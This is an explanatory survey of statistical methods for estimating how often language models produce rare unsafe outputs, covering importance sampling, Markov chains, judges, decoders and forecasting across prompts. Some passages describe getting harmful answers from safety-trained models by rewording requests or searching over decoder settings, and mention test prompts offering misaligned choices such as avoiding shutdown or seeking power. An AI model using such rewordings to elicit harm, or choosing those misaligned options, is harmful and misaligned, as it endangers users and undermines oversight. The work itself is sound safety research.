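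Particles can also move towards a rare event through a series of more likely ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes adaptive multilevel splitting, which applies when the event is a score above some threshold. The method sets a lower threshold that a reasonable fraction of the particles already pass, then replaces the rest with randomly altered copies of the survivors. It then raises the threshold and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that pass each threshold.

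If a tenth of the particles survive each level, six levels reach a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the particles were independent, a relative error of 10% would require about 5,400 per level, or 32,000 in total, compared with 100 million plain samples. The real number is higher because copies of the same survivor aren't fully independent.

This method needs a score that rises gradually as a response gets closer to unsafe, and a yes-or-no judge doesn't provide one. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent deleting important data. A judge can easily tell whether this happened, but no natural score measures progress towards it. A twist function could serve as the score. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) cites a method by Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu, Brian Summa and Zizhan Zheng that combines adaptive levels with twisted sequential Monte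 Carlo.

Particle methods have had mixed results in the available tests on rare text. For one story prompt with a reference probability of 9.06 × 10⁻⁵, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* reports that twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave an average estimate of 1.54 × 10⁻⁴, with a spread of 5.23 × 10⁻⁴. Of these estimates, 7.5% were zero. The spread is more than three times the average, which suggests that a few very large estimates pulled the average up. The paper's own method, weighted ensemble sampling, splits and merges particles according to a measure of progress taken from the model's internal representations. One version averaged 8.06 × 10⁻⁵ with a spread of 1.05 × 10⁻⁵, but other versions had spreads more than twenty times as large.

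Yang and colleagues tried a version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo that used a two-token lookahead instead of a learned twist. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was slightly less efficient than plain sampling, because resampling left copies of only a few prefixes.

### Estimates checked down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. It uses a surrogate, a smooth score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, instead of unsafe examples. A penalty limits how far the copy moves from the original and becomes stronger when the importance weights get too uneven.

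To check the results, they mostly used events whose probabilities they could measure another way, such as a particular token appearing in the output. For each ordinary sample, they added up the target token's exact next-token probabilities at every position until it appeared. The average of these sums estimates the probability of the event, and every sample contributes to it even if the token never appears. With about a million samples, this gave a relative error of 0.74% for an event with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Plain sampling would almost certainly have found no instances of that event. A tester whose judge only looks for one banned token could use this method directly, without a proposal or Gumbel noise, but it doesn't extend to a judge that has to read the whole response.

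On GPT-2 Small, with 50-token outputs and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the reference value 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Including training, the reduction was about 950-fold. The reductions were generally smaller on Gemma-2, a larger model.

The method also saved less computation on more complicated events. When the output had to contain "the", "was" and "connect" in any order, which had a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, plain sampling needed 11 times as much computation overall. For a similar event with a probability of 0.7%, training made the method use about 150 times as much computation as plain sampling. These tests show that importance sampling can work for probabilities far below 10⁻⁴, but they used surrogates designed for the event, and harmful answers have no equally obvious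 surrogate.

### Markov chains over whole responses

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid training a proposal. They start with one response, cut it at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result. Repeating these steps produces a Markov chain, and the acceptance rule makes the chain visit each response y with probability proportional to p(y)e^(−λφ(y)), where φ is a score and λ sets the strength and direction of the bias. They run chains at several values of λ. Each value has its own unknown partition function, and they estimate all of these together when they reweight the samples to the original model.

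They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. The chains generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, but reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling did. In the far tail, doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates by nearly their full size, so the estimates there are only rough. The hardest stories to read were often repetitive. One repeats the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, and the readability formula counts such a string as one very long word.

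Yang and colleagues compared this method with theirs on five tokens in ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small. They calculated that the Markov chains used 1.38 times as much computation.

| Token | Reference probability | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
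| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The chains never produced any of the three rarest tokens. Yang and colleagues used the same bias strengths for every token, so tuning them for each token might have helped.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another approach, which needs no importance weights, mixes the model's logits (the raw scores behind its next-token probabilities) with those of a less safe variant. A tester measures the rate of unsafe answers at mixtures where they are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to the original model.

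One test measured how well each method could separate harmful requests to which Qwen3-4B gave at least one unsafe answer in 100,000 from those to which it gave none. Extrapolation matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. It also did better than importance sampling with the less safe variant as the proposal, but that version of importance sampling lacked the refinements that Angell and colleagues use. The score depends only on how a method ranks the requests, so estimates that were all ten times too low would get the same score.

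Extrapolation is also biased if the line bends. Suppose the original model gives one kind of unsafe answer with probability 10⁻⁵ and another with probability 10⁻⁶, and the less safe variant makes only the rarer kind common. Extrapolating the measured trend then gives about 10⁻⁶, which is 11 times lower than the true total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

### When the proposal misses a kind of unsafe response

Importance sampling is unbiased but can fail in the same way. In the example with three responses, suppose the proposal gives the refusal probability 0.2, the long unsafe answer 0.799 and the short one 0.001. The short answer accounts for 80% of P(B), but 100 samples miss it 90% of the time. The estimate is then about 0.02, with an apparent standard error of 0.001, although the true value is 0.10. If the short answer appears once, its weight of 80 raises the estimate to about 0.82. Reducing the error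 to 10% would take about 64,000 samples, compared with 900 for plain sampling.

The usual diagnostics can't show that the proposal has missed part of the event, because they use only the weights in the sample. A common one, the effective sample size, falls when the weights are uneven, but Yang and colleagues point out that it can stay high no matter how much of the event the proposal has missed. Similarly, the Markov chains that never reached the rare tokens could still pass the standard convergence test.

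Average squared error can also be misleading, because an estimate can be at most 100% too low but thousands of times too high. Yang and colleagues' worst estimates were for a token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. They found that, by this measure, these estimates appeared to improve the most on plain sampling, because nearly all of them were too low.

One safeguard is to draw some of the responses from the original model. If each response comes from the original with probability 1/2 and from the altered copy otherwise, no weight can exceed 2. The method then never needs more than about twice as many samples as plain sampling. Angell and colleagues mix the two models separately at each token, so the limit is 2 per token, or 2¹⁰⁰ for a response of 100 tokens, which gives no practical protection.

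### What an unbiased estimate guarantees

An unbiased estimate that is never negative does give a guaranteed lower limit, however bad the proposal. Markov's inequality states that such an estimate has at most a 1/a chance of reaching a times its mean. Its mean here is P(B), so with a = 20,

P(B) > estimate/20, with at least 95% confidence.

The estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ that Angell and colleagues give for one request to Llama-3.1-8B therefore implies a 95% lower limit of 7 × 10⁻⁹ on P(B). Independent runs can tighten this limit. The chance that five independent estimates are all at least *a* × P(B) is at most 1/*a*⁵, so the smallest of the five divided by 1.82 is also a 95% lower limit. These limits hold only if the tester fixes the proposal before drawing the final samples, and they fail if the tester reports only the highest estimate from many requests. They also don't apply to extrapolation,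 which is biased.

Markov's inequality gives no upper limit on P(B), because an unbiased estimate can be close to zero in nearly every run and very large in the rest. The estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 is therefore evidence that P(B) is not much smaller, but it doesn't rule out a value a thousand times larger. Mixing in responses from the original model does give an upper limit, but lowering it to one in a million takes millions of samples, as with plain sampling.

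### The same guidance in a Gumbel search

Knowing P(unsafe | prefix) for every prefix would make both importance sampling and a Gumbel search easy, but importance sampling would benefit more. It could draw from the ideal proposal, and the weight of a single response would be exactly P(B). A Gumbel search would find the exact perturbed maximum, but that maximum would still be random, so an error of 10% would still take 100 maxima.

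Importance sampling remains unbiased and keeps its lower bound even when the prediction is imperfect. A Gumbel search that uses the same prediction to discard prefixes can discard the true maximum, which makes its estimate too low by an unknown amount. The search stays exact only if it has a guaranteed upper bound for each prefix, which a learned prediction doesn't provide.

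## From the estimate to deployment: the judge, the decoder, number precision and the range of prompts

Even an exact value of P(B) can be a poor guide to how often a deployed chatbot does harm, because P(B) is the probability that one judge flags the response to one prompt under one decoder. An estimate based on Gumbel noise also depends on how the computer generates random numbers.

### False alarms outnumber rare harms

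Suppose a model gives a harmful response with probability one in a million, and the judge flags every one. The judge also wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. The total probability of a flagged response is then about 0.000001 + 0.0001, or 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and only about one flagged response in 101 is harmful. Even a perfect estimator of P(B) would therefore overstate the probability of harm by a factor of about 100.

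In general, if the judge catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

P(B) = s · P(harm) + f · (1 − P(harm)).

A judge that misses half of the harmful responses only halves the first term. False alarms distort the estimate much more, because they add about f to the total no matter how rare harm is.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate f is rarely practical. To estimate P(harm) to within 50% in this example, the tester would have to know f to within half a percent of its value. That requires observing about 40,000 false alarms, which would take about 400 million correctly labeled harmless responses. f may also differ from prompt to prompt.

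Rechecking only the flagged responses, using a person or a slower and better model, takes less work. Multiplying P(B) by the share of them that is harmful gives the probability of a harmful response that the judge flags. But if only one flagged response in 101 is harmful, estimating that share with a 10% relative error requires rechecking about 10,000 flagged responses. The Gumbel estimators have the same problem. A hundred perturbed maxima still give P(B) to within about 10%, but on average only one of the hundred winning responses would be harmful. With importance sampling, the tester adds up only the weights of the responses confirmed as harmful.

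If a second automated judge accepts only one in 1,000 of the first judge's false alarms, the remaining false alarms have a total probability of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the probability of a truly harmful response. However, the two judges may well make the same mistakes, for example by flagging any detailed discussion of a crime. Rechecking also can't recover harmful responses the first judge missed.

Searching for likely unsafe responses makes false alarms a bigger problem. In this example, false alarms have 100 times as much probability as the harmful responses, so the most likely flagged text is probably a false alarm. A lower bound from enumeration could then count only harmless text and still be valid for the set the judge flags. Rechecking every text counted in the bound fixes this if the second check is correct. A proposal trained on the judge's verdicts has a similar weakness, because training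 favours any text the judge flags, harmful or not.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that testing for catastrophic behaviour on a very wide range of inputs without false positives would require a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident. Such a definition would exclude most of the lesser harms that safety tests usually measure.

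### Word lists and model judges

A word list is fast and predictable but ignores the meaning of the text. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compare a few simple substitutes for a judge in tests on dangerous chemicals and biological substances. One is the probability of a single fixed sentence containing the instructions. This probability can be computed in one run of the model, but it leaves out every other way of wording the same instructions.

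Another measure is the probability of a keyword, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas, once the model has already written the start of that sentence. This is just as fast and gives higher values, but it is realistic only if a user can write the beginning of the model's answer. Jones and colleagues also sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. This allows for different wordings, but it also counts warnings not to mix bleach with other cleaners.

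A model judge can take an answer's meaning into account. The StrongREJECT classifier that Angell and colleagues used is a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a small language model. Under its instructions, a legal or ethical disclaimer doesn't make an answer a refusal if the answer still contains useful information. One answer about fake identity documents warned that making them is illegal and then began to list general steps. It scored 0.75, exactly the threshold for being counted as harmful. With a threshold of 1.0, the same answer would count as safe and P(B) would be lower, with no change to the model.

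For flattery and made-up facts, Angell and colleagues used a larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored each answer separately for the trait and for coherence. An answer counted only if both scores were at least 50 out of 100. The coherence score helps exclude nonsense, which a heavily altered proposal can produce and a judge might otherwise flag.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and could miss harm done by a sufficiently capable misaligned model. P(B) could then fall as the model became more dangerous.

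### Each decoder has its own P(B)

Many chatbots don't sample from the full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p. Both then rescale the probabilities of the kept tokens to sum to 1.

Suppose a response starts with "Sure" with probability 10⁻⁴ and otherwise with "I". Responses that start with "Sure" are unsafe 1% of the time, and the others are always safe. The table shows how the decoder changes P(B), assuming for simplicity that the 1% stays the same.

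| Decoder | Probability of "Sure" | P(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.3 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Temperature 1.0 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are exact for those decoders, but they may not hold under other settings, and anyone with the model's weights can change the settings. Angell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and others in which searching over decoder settings was enough to get harmful answers from safety-trained models. The relevant P(B) for a chat service with fixed settings is the one under those settings, while for a model with public weights the highest P(B) over all plausible settings matters more.

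A tester can also use samples from the full distribution to estimate P(B) for a restricted decoder, weighting each response by its probability under the restricted decoder divided by its probability under the full distribution. A response that contains a token the decoder discards gets a weight of zero. This is importance sampling with the full model as the proposal. The tester can't use samples from a top-p decoder to estimate P(B) for the full distribution, because that decoder never produces the responses it rules out.

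### The ceiling on Gumbel noise

Gumbel noise, −ln(−ln U), is large only when the random number U is very close to 1, and a computer can store only a limited number of digits. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, calculate that the largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which caps the noise at 16.64. With 64-bit numbers the cap is 36.74. The documentation for JAX, a numerical computing library, gives a maximum of about 16 for 32-bit Gumbel samples in the default mode and about 32 in a "high" mode, which takes roughly twice the computation.

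A token with probability 10⁻⁹ has a log-probability of −20.7, so with 32-bit noise its total can't exceed −4.1. It can be chosen only if every likely token has a total below that, which practically never happens. Zheng and colleagues derive an exact formula for choices made with capped noise. If a token has a small probability p and likelier tokens have almost all the rest, the formula gives a frequency of about

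p · exp(−2⁻²⁴/p).

| Token's probability | Actual frequency, as a share of the correct one |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 94% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 55% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.3% |
| 10⁻⁹ | practically 0 |

The cap applies to each token separately, so a response that needs a single token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would essentially never appear. A response made unlikely by six tokens with a probability of 1% each is hardly affected, although its total probability is even lower, at 10⁻¹².

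Zheng and colleagues discovered the problem in masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. At each step, the program uses Gumbel noise to choose between leaving a blank empty and filling it with a token. With 2,048 steps, a blank has about a 1 in 2,048 chance of being filled at the first step. A token that should fill it 0.01% of the time therefore has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ in that draw, and a program using capped noise chooses it only about 30% as often as it should.

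To confirm the cause, they generated eight texts with each of three versions of the random numbers.

| Random numbers | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| 64-bit, with the 32-bit cap added | 5.12 | 28.64 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, and lower is usually better. Entropy measures the variety of tokens. Adding the cap to 64-bit numbers reproduced the 32-bit results, so the cap was responsible. It had made the texts score better on perplexity by making them more repetitive. In an extreme case with 50,000 steps, the model wrote little except the word "lane". Earlier researchers had concluded from such low perplexities that masked diffusion models write better than ordinary language models.

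Ordinary language models may use the same kind of noise. Zheng and colleagues note that PyTorch's sampling function, which Llama and Mistral models use, relies on the Gumbel-max trick. They found no notable problem at 32 bits when a model generates one token at a time, and suggest that the main problem in diffusion models was a change in the order in which blanks get filled. Their test measured perplexity and entropy, which a token with a probability of 10⁻⁸ barely affects, so it can't show whether such tokens appear at the right rate.

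If the deployed chatbot uses capped noise, its output distribution differs from the one the model computes. At 2.5 billion messages a day, an unsafe opening token with a probability of 10⁻⁸ should appear about 25 times a day without the cap, but only about once every 15 days with it. The exact sum would then overstate the risk until a software update removed the cap. If only the tester's program has the cap, the chatbot's behaviour is unchanged and the estimate is wrong.

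The size of the error depends on the number of unsafe responses. In the exponential race, the cap on the noise adds 2⁻²⁴/p to the arrival time of a response with probability p. If there is only one unsafe response, this is negligible compared with its average arrival time of 1/p. But in the earlier example with 10²⁰ unsafe responses, the largest noise value should be about 46, but the cap limits it to 16.64. The perturbed maximum is then about 29 nats too low, and the estimate of P(B) is too small by a factor of about 6 × 10¹². With 64-bit numbers, the maximum is still about 9 nats too low. Drawing the noise from the top down largely avoids this error, because the program draws the highest total of a whole group of responses as a single number.

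### Twenty-five ways to ask the same question

The wording of the prompt can matter far more than the estimation method. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a language model from xAI, rewrite each StrongREJECT request in 25 ways that were not meant to trick the model under test. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four requests related to biological hazards, which left 309. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate P(B) for every rewrite. The table shows two of the requests, each with the highest estimate among its 25 rewrites.

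| Request | Model | Original wording | Highest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

For Phi-4, rewording the first request to ask for ways to "belittle someone" raised its estimate by a factor of 300 million. The estimate for the original wording is too small to check by sampling, but Angell and colleagues could check the highest-scoring rewrites. They drew 200 ordinary responses to them, and the results roughly matched the estimates.

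They also compared the original and highest-scoring wordings of 100 requests, using 100 ordinary responses to each. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These new samples matter because the highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate.

The rewrites don't always keep the original's exact meaning. One changed using a drone to "spy on people" to using it to "monitor individuals", which sounds more innocent, but real users' wording varies in this way too. If users chose at random between the original xenophobia request and its 25 rewrites, Phi-4's average unsafe probability would be at least 0.19/26, or 0.7%. That is about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording, so we would learn very little about the risk from this request by measuring the original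 to within 10%.

Angell and colleagues then tried to predict the risk from prompts they had not tested. If a share s of prompts have a P(B) above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts does is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If s is one in 1,000, the chance is 63% for 1,000 new prompts. They pooled all 7,725 rewrites, measured s on a random 30% of them and predicted the results for the other 70%. The predictions were close to the observed results at different thresholds.

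This was a fairly easy test. A random split of the rewrites puts some versions of nearly every request in both groups, so it mostly tests new wordings of familiar requests. The method also predicts zero risk for any threshold that none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation prompts exceeds. By the rule of 3, however, s could be as high as 0.13%, and at that rate at least one of the 5,400 remaining prompts would almost certainly exceed the threshold.

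### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues extrapolate beyond the highest observed value using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each prompt's unsafe probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

For many distributions, the share of prompts with a score above ψ falls roughly exponentially once ψ is large enough, so the logarithm of that share roughly follows a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it.

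As a result, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an unsafe probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 in 100,000. For the worst of a million, it is about 0.3%.

This use of the Gumbel distribution differs from the Gumbel-max trick. The trick uses the formula for ψ to turn a uniform random number into Gumbel noise, but here the formula converts a measured probability, without adding noise. The maximum here is over prompts, whereas the perturbed maximum is over responses to one prompt. The Gumbel-max identity is exact for any set of weights, while the straight line is an assumption that may fail beyond the tested prompts.

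In the main experiment by Jones and colleagues, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They used the probability of a fixed sentence in place of P(B). The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude.

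The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a model look safe enough to release.

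A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to a real safety evaluation. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But with 100 answers per prompt, the lowest nonzero rate they could measure was 1%, so the probabilities in this test were much higher than those of the fixed sentences.

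In another experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that set up a model as, for example, a business or medical assistant. They then asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as seeking more power or avoiding being shut down. This experiment didn't need a judge because the model's probability of choosing the misaligned action is known exactly. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no evaluation prompt had reached 0.5.

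The worst prompt isn't always the main concern. If a chatbot gives one answer to each of n prompts with unsafe probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million probability of producing an unsafe output, the chance of at least one unsafe output is 63%, even though no single prompt stands out. Jones and colleagues also forecast this aggregate risk from 1,000 evaluation prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

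All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. BEAVER's certificate for a collection of prompts has the same limitation. Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts on a different distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the evaluation set, whereas a forecast from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would cover a million times as many.

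Errors in the individual estimates carry over into the forecast too. The line depends only on the ten highest scores, and the highest of many noisy estimates tend to be too high. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to get better estimates for the highest-scoring prompts, as do Angell and colleagues.

### Random prompts and a greedy decoder

Wu and Hilton study the opposite case, in which only the prompt is random. Their models decode greedily, so a given prompt always produces the same next token. They estimate the probability that a random prompt makes the model produce a particular token.

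They used three small transformers and eight distributions of prompts, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. They ran 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion, through each model to get reference values. They tested their methods on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, allowing each method only 65,536 model runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would almost always return zero. The reference values are imprecise at the bottom of this range because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

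Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that search for prompts likely to produce the token. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, can make an estimate without finding such a prompt. It records the model's final activations for n random prompts, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. It then counts how many of the resulting n² artificial activations would produce the token. With 65,536 prompts, there are again about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only approximately true.

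Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. A simpler method based on a bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number. Wu and Hilton still see a case for methods that don't search, such as when a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Importance sampling would fail on such a model because it has to find those inputs, and so would a search for a perturbed maximum.

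*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of this work, adds that more advanced methods such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo might have done better than the two forms of importance sampling. It also points out that a filter can easily block a single unwanted token. The behaviours that matter in practice involve long responses or a series of actions, which the experiments don't cover.

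### How to score an estimate of a rare event

Comparing such methods requires a measure of error, and the choice can decide which method looks best. Ordinary squared error is unsuitable because it treats 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ as almost identical. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura-Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who is unsure of the true probability minimizes the expected loss by reporting its mean. If P(B) is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸, the mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which also gives the correct expected number of unsafe responses. Squared error on the log scale isn't proper, because its expected value is lowest at 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times below the mean.

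The Itakura-Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and importance sampling often returns zero when it finds no suitable prompt. Wu and Hilton avoid this by fitting a curve that adjusts each method's estimates before scoring. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that the fit uses the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. It proposes a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

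∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε is zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura-Saito loss, and α = 1.5 gives the same loss for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high.

The paper uses this loss to compare Quadratic Logit Decomposition with a new method that applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations. With α = 1.5, the new method did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better, because it tends to overestimate and this loss mainly penalises underestimates. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer overestimates, unless they have limited time to investigate false alarms.

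The new loss still penalizes an estimate of zero heavily. With the settings used for α = 2 and a true probability of one in a million, the loss is about three million, compared with 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, so a single zero can dominate a method's average score. All of these losses require a trustworthy reference value. Wu and Hilton could get one from billions of runs because their models were tiny and produced a single token. For full responses from a large chatbot, nobody has reference values for unsafe probabilities near one in a billion.
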